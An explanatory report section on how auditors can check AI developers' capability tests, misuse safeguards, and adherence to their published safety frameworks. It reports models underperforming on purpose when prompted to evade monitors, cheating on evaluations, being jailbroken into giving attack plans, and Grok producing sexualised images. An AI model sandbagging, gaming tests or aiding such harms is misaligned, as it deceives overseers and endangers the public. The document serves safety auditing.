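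Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse requests, avoids most of this guesswork. OpenAI used such versions in its tests for the Critical biological threshold. An auditor should ask for helpful-only results at the lower threshold too, and check that the extra training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities.

A model might deliberately hide an ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. A low score is therefore now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though this result doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being asked.

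Tests can also make models look more skilled than they are. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test built from known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

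Auditors need to read the transcripts of a test as well as the scores, because they can't explain an odd score otherwise. OpenAI has retired a test in which its model Astra had to find the one protein in five that would bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer. The final version scored 0.0 per cent, although picking one protein at random should score about 20 per cent. Perhaps it chose several proteins or none.

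### When a score crosses a threshold

The thresholds need as much checking as the scores. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds in the table, and OpenAI treated it as High for biology as a precaution. But the company thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire them. Retiring them would leave one result above its threshold and one below. OpenAI doesn't explain how many thresholds a model has to exceed. An auditor should ask for a document, written before the results, that states the decision rule.

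The basis of a threshold can also be unclear. For the published protocols, OpenAI describes 54 per cent as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but in February's GPT-5.3-Codex card it called the same figure the experts' consensus score. A consensus score is based on the experts' most common answers, so it normally differs from the 80th-percentile score, though the two might coincide. The individual scores of the 19 scientists who took the test would show which description is right.

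Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical biological capability. On one, which measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a protein's function, it scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. The threshold was 0.60, which OpenAI chose after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and expects to revise its methods. This is a fair way to begin with a new test, but OpenAI set the threshold and also benefited when its model stayed below it. Dated records could show whether OpenAI chose 0.60 before it saw the score.

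OpenAI has often treated a model as capable of dangerous cyberattacks because it could not rule this out. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cyberattacks because the model passed all three relevant tests. Passing them was necessary for the rating but did not prove that the model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology when it released the model in July 2025, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause biological harm.

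This rule is cautious when a model passes but less so when one narrowly fails, because a single failed test can keep the model in the lower category. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. That model scored 87 per cent on the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. The company ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but an auditor should ask how much the decision depended on those three attempts.

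OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied the same reasoning to Astra in August, before the company confirmed the Critical rating. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra break into a browser and an operating system that they considered hardened. The company rated its model more severely than the outside test alone would have required. An auditor would still want to know what each team meant by "hardened", since the Critical threshold depends on that word.

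### The layers of protection

OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it can place barriers all along the chain. Developers mostly use five kinds of barrier. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. Filters, usually smaller AI models, screen users' requests and the model's answers. Account checks limit the most sensitive abilities to people and organisations the developer has vetted. Abuse monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over time and can lead to a ban. Weight security is meant to stop thieves from copying the model and running it without the other four barriers.

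| Safeguard | What OpenAI published for Astra | What an auditor should request | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Scores on harmful and harmless requests | The requests, the grading rules and results by topic | Users can train them away |
| Filters | The design, and tests on selected difficult cases | Catches and false alarms on real traffic | Users can leave them out |
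| Account checks | The general conditions for trusted access | Numbers of accounts approved, rejected and hijacked | Private copies need no account |
| Abuse monitoring | The range of possible penalties | Time from first warning to ban, and how many banned users return | The developer can't see private use |
| Weight security | A list of controls | Penetration tests and access logs | No secret remains to protect |

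OpenAI reports that Astra refuses dangerous requests much more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests of the model alone use requests that attacking AI models wrote to get past safety training. Astra safely handled 98.2 per cent of those on the most severe biological topics, compared with 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.5 per cent of those on cyberattacks, compared with 59.0 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the attacking models had practised on the older models. To test whether the improvement carries over to new attacks, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacking model it had not used in training.

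Results depend heavily on who decides what counts as harmful. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biological requests and 97.0 per cent of those that could serve either good or bad ends. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on its own list of requests, and the model refused 82.9 per cent of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. These results don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI permits some requests that SecureBio would block. But a buyer who sees only the 99.8 per cent figure learns how well Astra follows OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy is strict enough.

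Account checks can greatly affect what a user can do with a model. With its standard protections, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw, but with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. Defenders need this ability to work out which flaws to repair first. But a criminal who took over one of their accounts would gain it too, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. It doesn't report how often anyone has misused or stolen such an account.

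There is even less evidence on the security of model weights. OpenAI lists encryption, access controls, restrictions on outgoing data and dedicated detection systems, but gives no results from tests of them. Publishing the details could help thieves, but an auditor could read the results in confidence and report only whether the controls met a named standard.

### Why an auditor should test each layer alone

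Several weak safeguards can protect well together if they don't fail for the same reasons. If a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and the model alone would answer 1 per cent of all harmful requests, only 1 in 2,000 should get through both, as long as the failures are unrelated. If the same disguise works on both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful biological requests separately from training its filters, to make shared failures less likely. An auditor can check for shared failures by counting how often the model answers requests that the filter missed.

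SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how one working safeguard can hide the failure of another. With all production safeguards on, the new model's system refused every request in a set asking for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. When SecureBio tested an early version without the biological filters, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of them. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

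SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem four days later. OpenAI provided an updated version on 6 November that refused every request even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November. The problem would have mattered to users because filters can fail and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen a perfect score both before and after the repair.

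This is about the best kind of evidence an outside tester can produce, since it led to a measurable correction before release. It also required unusual access, because nobody could have found the fault through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

### What a 95 per cent filter does in practice

A filter's accuracy figures can mislead when misuse is rare. Suppose users send 100 million requests and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are malicious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests stops 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,000 requests, it raises about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings are then correct.

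A company that banned everyone the filter flagged would be acting on about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. It could instead hire people to read all 101,000 flagged conversations, which would considerably reduce its customers' privacy, or raise the filter's threshold and miss more attacks.

A common solution is to add a second, more careful filter that checks only what the first one flags. OpenAI uses a fast filter to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower model to determine which responses to block. In the example, if the second filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests it checks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 900 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones remain. Nearly half of the warnings are now correct, but the number of missed attacks has roughly doubled, from 50 to about 100.

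An auditor needs three figures for the whole system: the share of malicious requests it catches, the share of harmless ones it flags, and an estimate of how common misuse is. OpenAI tests its monitors on a mixture of difficult cases from real traffic, examples from its investigators, and artificial conversations. This mixture is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't resemble ordinary traffic, so nobody can use it to calculate how many innocent users the system blocks in a day.

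### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection and the model refuses them all. The auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, so to support a claim of less than 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests, all refused.

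Even that applies only to requests like those in the collection. Attackers try many versions of a request rather than picking at random, and they keep and share what works. A model that refuses 99.9 per cent of ordinary harmful requests may fail almost every time once someone has found the right wording. Specialists call a method that works across many requests a universal jailbreak.

For this reason, an average refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker. OpenAI also reports a stricter test, in which an attacking AI gets a fixed number of attempts and can learn from each answer. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well. An auditor should compare the number of attempts with how many a real attacker could make.

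One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an older graphics processor. It found new ways to get the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also searched but found no jailbreak that met the agreed criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers could often see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, while the outside companies saw only which safeguard had blocked a request. This difference in access may explain the different results.

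### What government testers have found

UK AISI probably has the longest public record of testing safeguards from outside. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of evaluations up to late 2025. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), UK AISI found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours. Protection also varied between companies, so a good result for one developer shouldn't reassure the customers of another.

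An attack that takes experts several hours will put off many casual users but not a well-funded group. The time needed can also fall again. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's later results for Astra suggest that defences have improved since then, but those results come mostly from OpenAI and the companies it chose. An auditor should check the date of any robustness claim and ask whether the developer has repeated the test with newer attacks.

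The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. This finding does not establish how well the model's safeguards work. A developer that cites a government evaluation should therefore specify whether it covered the model's capabilities, its safeguards or both.

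### Released weights

Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy without filters, accounts or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. An auditor of an open release should therefore focus mainly on what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with the weights. UK AISI tested this method in October 2026 on open models that work with proteins. It found that the method reduced the dangerous abilities without much damage to the useful ones, but that the protection did not necessarily last after further training. A developer that relies on this method should show how much extra training and data it takes to restore the dangerous abilities.

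Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month gap also held for Astra, open models with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. Restrictions on Astra would then have given defenders a few useful months to repair their systems, but not permanent protection.

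Open weights make capability tests easier to check. Researchers can run the same model on the same questions as often as they like without the developer's permission, and can train away its refusals to test the capabilities they hide. This partly makes up for the lost safeguards, but the results come too late to stop the release.

### What an outsider can repeat

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests of a closed model such as Astra. Four of the cyber tests in its system card are public benchmarks, and OpenAI took its questions about published protocols from a public collection. Researchers can run these on the released model, but its safeguards will block many of the tasks. A low score might therefore reflect effective safeguards rather than a lack of capability, and only the developer can supply a version without them.

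Scores can also differ because the grading method or model version has changed. OpenAI changed how it scores ExploitBench, which raised the results slightly, and improved the grader of another public cyber test. Its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. An outsider who repeats a test should record the date, model version, settings, computing budget and grading method, and should expect the developer to publish the same details.

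Everyday misuse is easier to test from outside. A researcher with an ordinary account can ask for a hundred fraudulent letters, count the refusals and show the results to anyone. OpenAI's own tests use difficult examples from real conversations, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Independent tests with a published sampling method could therefore add a lot. UK AISI has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Before testing, researchers should check whether the developer's safe harbour covers their work, because the company's monitoring may flag them as criminals.

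Outsiders can't check much of the evidence that matters most for catastrophic misuse. They can't repeat the tests that use private question sets, the experiments with unpublished data or the tests on helpful-only models. They also can't measure false alarms on real traffic, how quickly developers ban users or how secure the model weights are.

Developers could narrow the gap without publishing anything dangerous by giving the number of questions, refusals and attempts for every result, explaining how they set each threshold, and stating which results decided the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does some of this by separating the evaluations used for each rating from those included for information. These details let a reader check whether the conclusion follows from the figures, but checking the figures themselves requires an auditor with access to the model, the logs and the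 people who ran the tests.

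## Comparing published policy with what companies and models do

An outsider can compare what a developer has promised with what people can see it do, without special access. They can check whether the company ran the test, published the report or set up the reward scheme that it promised. They can also check whether the model refuses what the usage policy forbids. A company can do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, it might publish every report on time while its chatbot writes phishing emails for anyone who asks.

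### Scoring a company against its promises

A reviewer can check a company by listing each promise with its date and turning it into a yes-or-no question. The reviewer then searches for public evidence up to a fixed date and records each answer with the document that supports it. Writing the questions is the hard part, because most promises are too vague to turn into yes-or-no questions.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. It split the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence on 16 companies up to the end of 2024. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to name such a team and show in its documents that the team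 had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, and the whole team then settled those scores. Random answers would have differed about half the time, so the scoring was far from arbitrary, but the wording of the commitments left a lot of room for interpretation.

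The average score across the 30 indicators was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored lowest with 13.3, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

For misuse, the scores on individual commitments are more informative than the total, which includes points for supporting AI education and research on problems such as climate change. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) satisfied two of the three indicators. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits the company scores, because the average would be just under 21 per cent even if all five companies that scored above zero had satisfied two indicators. Half the companies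 also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

Some high scores are misleading too. The average for marking synthetic sound and images was 92 per cent, but eight of the companies received full marks despite making no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

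### What a missing document proves

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company may keep quiet about a good programme for catching insiders who try to steal model weights, because the details would help a thief. It may also have given a government information that it isn't free to publish.

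Silence counts more against a company the more likely the company would be to speak up if it had done what it promised. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has an insider-threat programme. If 30 per cent of companies with such a programme mention it publicly, and companies without one never claim to have it, silence lowers that chance only to about 41 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). But if the company had promised to publish a description, and 95 per cent of companies with a programme would keep that promise, silence would lower the chance to about 5 per cent (0.025 ÷ 0.525).

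A checker should therefore note whether the company promised to do something or to show publicly that it had done it. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments include a public report after six months on what each company did. The White House accord of September 2026 has no provision for such a report, which would be due at the end of March 2027.

Published evidence can also overstate what a company does. The researchers used only the companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports. This treats companies equally, but a company could earn points by describing a practice that its staff ignore.

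### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains containing 37 indicators. The table shows the results overall and in the three domains most relevant to misuse.

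| Company | Overall grade | Average score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
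| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text, but the C in its table is more consistent with the other grades, which appear to be rounded down. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, and Anthropic received a C+ for a score of 2.66.

One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It says leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflict with those reassurances. This is a reason to distrust general assurances, but it doesn't show that any of the three companies broke a specific clause of its framework.

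The findings on testing are more concrete. No company had run a trial of how much its assessed flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Readers can compare both findings with the companies' system cards.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. It says it often can't tell whether a company has poor safeguards or merely discloses little about good ones, and that it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights. It also acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

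The grading adds to the uncertainty. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the average grades. A C could mean that every reviewer gave the company a C, or that half gave it a B and half a D. The framework domain also uses indicators from SaferAI, the group behind the study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, so any agreement between the two rankings is only partly independent confirmation.

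The publisher's own views also matter. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that position and still manage misuse well. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI four months earlier over a case discussed below. The institute selected reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and averaging limits any one reviewer's influence. Still, anyone relying on the index should read the evidence sheets behind the grades.

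### Turning a policy into test prompts

To check a model, a tester takes a sentence from the developer's policy and writes requests to test whether the model follows it. A person or another model then judges the answers, and the tester counts the violations. The sentence can come from a usage policy or from a behaviour specification, which describes how the developer wants its models to act.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model wrote prompts to test each statement, a second answered them, and a third judged whether each answer followed the statement. The researchers selected 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, and tested 16 models from six developers.

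For the main result, each company's own model judged that company's answers, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when its maker's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI 75.9 and Google 64. Scores averaged across judges from all three companies were similar, so the models don't seem to have rated their own company's answers much more favourably.

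These scores don't rank the companies fairly, because each company's models had to follow different rules, and easier rules produce higher scores. Easier rules can't fully explain the differences, however, since Anthropic's models also followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Google's score is the least certain because it is based on rules written for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

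The figures also don't measure how often ordinary users see a violation, because the researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers. Results for a single rule are also imprecise. If a model follows a rule in 16 of 20 randomly chosen tests, its true compliance rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent.

Sometimes a model fails a compliance test because the rule itself is flawed. OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR failed this test, although CPR might have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had applied the rule's narrow wording rather than its purpose.

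*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models. When the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers traced many of these disagreements to rules that were contradictory, ambiguous or not detailed enough. If a checker finds many violations of one clause, it makes sense to check the clause for these flaws before blaming the model.

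OpenAI now runs a test of this kind itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the company's specification, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, so they reveal little about how the models respond to attackers. The test also averages fewer than three prompts for each part of the specification.

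The scores also don't reflect how serious a violation is. One prompt contains an instruction to write only one haiku, followed by a user request for three. Writing three counts as one violation, the same as any other failure in the test. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

Chan wants developers to include a test for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why there is none. He also wants them to measure compliance after release and describe how they prevent violations. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. xAI's August 2025 framework described no measures to prevent such changes. Tests before release could not have caught that failure, because somebody changed the prompt afterwards.

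Publishing compliance scores could make specifications worse. Chan warns that a company under pressure to report high scores might make its rules vaguer or remove those that are hard for its models to follow. A checker should therefore compare the current specification with earlier versions before treating a higher score as an improvement.

### Testing chatbots as people use them

Policy-based benchmarks combine the rules of many organisations into one test. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) covers 314 specific risks drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. This breadth is useful because at most one earlier benchmark covered 21 of its 45 broader risk categories. But a model can lose marks for answering a request that its own developer allows and another company forbids. To measure compliance with one developer's policy, a checker would have to select the questions that match it.

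*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out further weaknesses in AIR-Bench. The benchmark uses single questions and answers, its list of risks isn't updated automatically, and it doesn't explain how a score relates to the risk once people are using the model. The Future of Life Institute used AIR-Bench as part of its evidence on current harms, so these weaknesses also affect the institute's grades.

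A chatbot can also behave differently from the model inside it, because the company adds instructions, filters and tools. Researchers usually test models through an API, an interface for other software. Those results do not reliably show what chatbot users will see, according to the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

Testing the chatbot itself takes longer. The researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, running all the SpecEval prompts would take about two days per chatbot. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated testing, even for research, which can make its other rules harder to check.

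The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including plans for school shootings and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave actionable help in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

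Individual chatbots varied widely around the average. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half, and Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, which is a good reason to repeat it but doesn't show that the new models do better.

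Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. ChatGPT supplied campus maps, which an attacker could easily find elsewhere, so the 75 per cent figure does not measure marginal risk. But an answer that adds little to the danger can still break a policy against helping people plan violence.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested a broader range of models in 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* reports nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, each to a plain question with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned the user about the danger but still supplied the material, and a careless tester could count those warnings as refusals.

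The testers had deliberately included two models that had lost their safety training. If every model was asked the same number of questions, the other 25 refused about 61 per cent of the time. Even this figure is weak evidence about any one developer, since 23 of the 27 models had open weights and they came from companies around the world.

The models fulfilled 17 per cent of requests when the testers announced a harmful intent, and 42 per cent when the testers kept the technical content the same but claimed to be researchers. Some policies may allow more help for research, so some of the extra answers may not have been violations. But because anyone can claim to be a researcher, a checker should send the same request with several stated purposes and report the results for each purpose separately.

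Responses also varied by topic. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but fulfilled roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. A test covering only explosives would have made the safeguards look much better than they were.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four first refused, then supplied information for hypothetical attacks. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says the investigators bypassed the safeguards to obtain plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

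These successes show why testers shouldn't stop at the first refusal, since all four chatbots would have looked safe if they had. The successes don't establish how often the safeguards fail.

### OpenAI and the disputed safeguard clause

To determine whether a company broke a particular rule, a checker has to compare the rule's wording with what the company did and how it explained itself, because scores can't settle that question.

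GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, had a High rating for cyberattacks. Under the company's framework, that rating required safeguards against misuse and, on some readings, also against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI described several layers of protection against attackers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment.

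Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". The company argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that the model could not. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

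Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Neither did the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and so isn't a neutral observer. California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The breach is therefore disputed and unproven, and even by OpenAI's account the rule was unclear. The timing counts against the company, because it explained its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model when it could have amended the framework beforehand. An auditor should apply the text as it stood before the release and ask for earlier internal documents showing how OpenAI's staff understood it. But the dispute is about misalignment, so it is not evidence that the model lacked protection against misuse.

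### Google and the evaluations of an older model

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

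The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, users had a new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

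The rule was clear enough to apply, even though Google doesn't define "material". A score more than twice as high would normally count as material, though part of the gain could come from giving the same model more time to reason. It is unknown whether Google broke the rule. The quoted clause requires evaluations, and Google says it ran some. If they covered the dangers in its framework and took place before the launch, Google may have complied without publishing anything. An auditor could settle this with records showing which version of the model Deep Think used on 12 February and when the additional evaluations took place.

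### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case involves a number. In August 2025, the company published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

xAI broke the rule as Gallagher describes it. The company could easily have included an exception for coding models in its framework, but it offered one only to justify a model that had failed. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do.

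A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the model's true rate could be above 50 per cent. An auditor should ask how many times xAI ran the test and whether it reported every result.

MASK measures whether a model lies, not whether it helps criminals, so this case is only indirect evidence about misuse. But it does show the value of a numerical limit, because outsiders could identify the failure from one published score. The arguments about OpenAI and Google depend instead on the meaning of words and on private records.

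### Grok's sexualised images

Everyday misuse caused the most direct harm in these cases. People used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cited the "mass generation" of child sexual abuse material and the use of Grok to "nudify" people, and xAI received an F for current harms. The company didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the index doesn't include its account.

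It is harder to name a rule that xAI itself broke. A usage policy mainly binds users, so someone who makes a forbidden image violates it, but the company does so only if it also promised to prevent or stop such use. Safety frameworks generally don't cover sexual images. There was a published limit on dishonesty, but there seems to have been none on how often Grok could produce sexual images. An auditor therefore appears to have no relevant company rule to check against, although the harm is far better documented than in the other three cases.

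A developer could make its handling of sexualised images of real people auditable by promising to refuse a stated share of test requests for them, remove reported images within a set time and publish the results. Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images needs special legal arrangements, because the tester could otherwise commit a crime by generating them.

### When companies held back

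Some policies appear to have constrained the companies that wrote them. OpenAI, for example, paused some internal work on Astra under its rule on Critical models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the new safeguards for training and testing required substantial engineering work and meaningful amounts of computing power. OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

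Following a rule is better evidence of a company's commitment when it brings expense and delay. But the account of that expense and delay comes from OpenAI, which was then asking California to require similar monitoring and security from others. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. The breach at Hugging Face also gave OpenAI reasons to slow down even without its framework. The pause is still the clearest case here of a developer acting as its published rule required.

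Anthropic has suspended general releases until its misuse filters improve. The company seems to have acted by choice, so the suspension is more evidence of its leaders' caution than of a binding rule. A checker who scored only the written policy would have missed it. The suspension also created a new promise to check, because when general releases resume, Anthropic should be able to show what its filters caught before the pause, what they catch afterwards, and who decided that the improvement was enough.

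## Checking transparency reports and incident reports

To show that its misuse filters have improved, Anthropic will need figures on what they catch and what they miss. Developers publish a lot about misuse but rarely include those figures. They disclose information through a report with each new model, occasional accounts of misuse they have stopped, notices to authorities after serious incidents, and answers to international questionnaires.

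The report that accompanies a new model is usually a system card, published on release day. It can therefore describe tests but not what customers later did with the model. Each company also chooses its own tests, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

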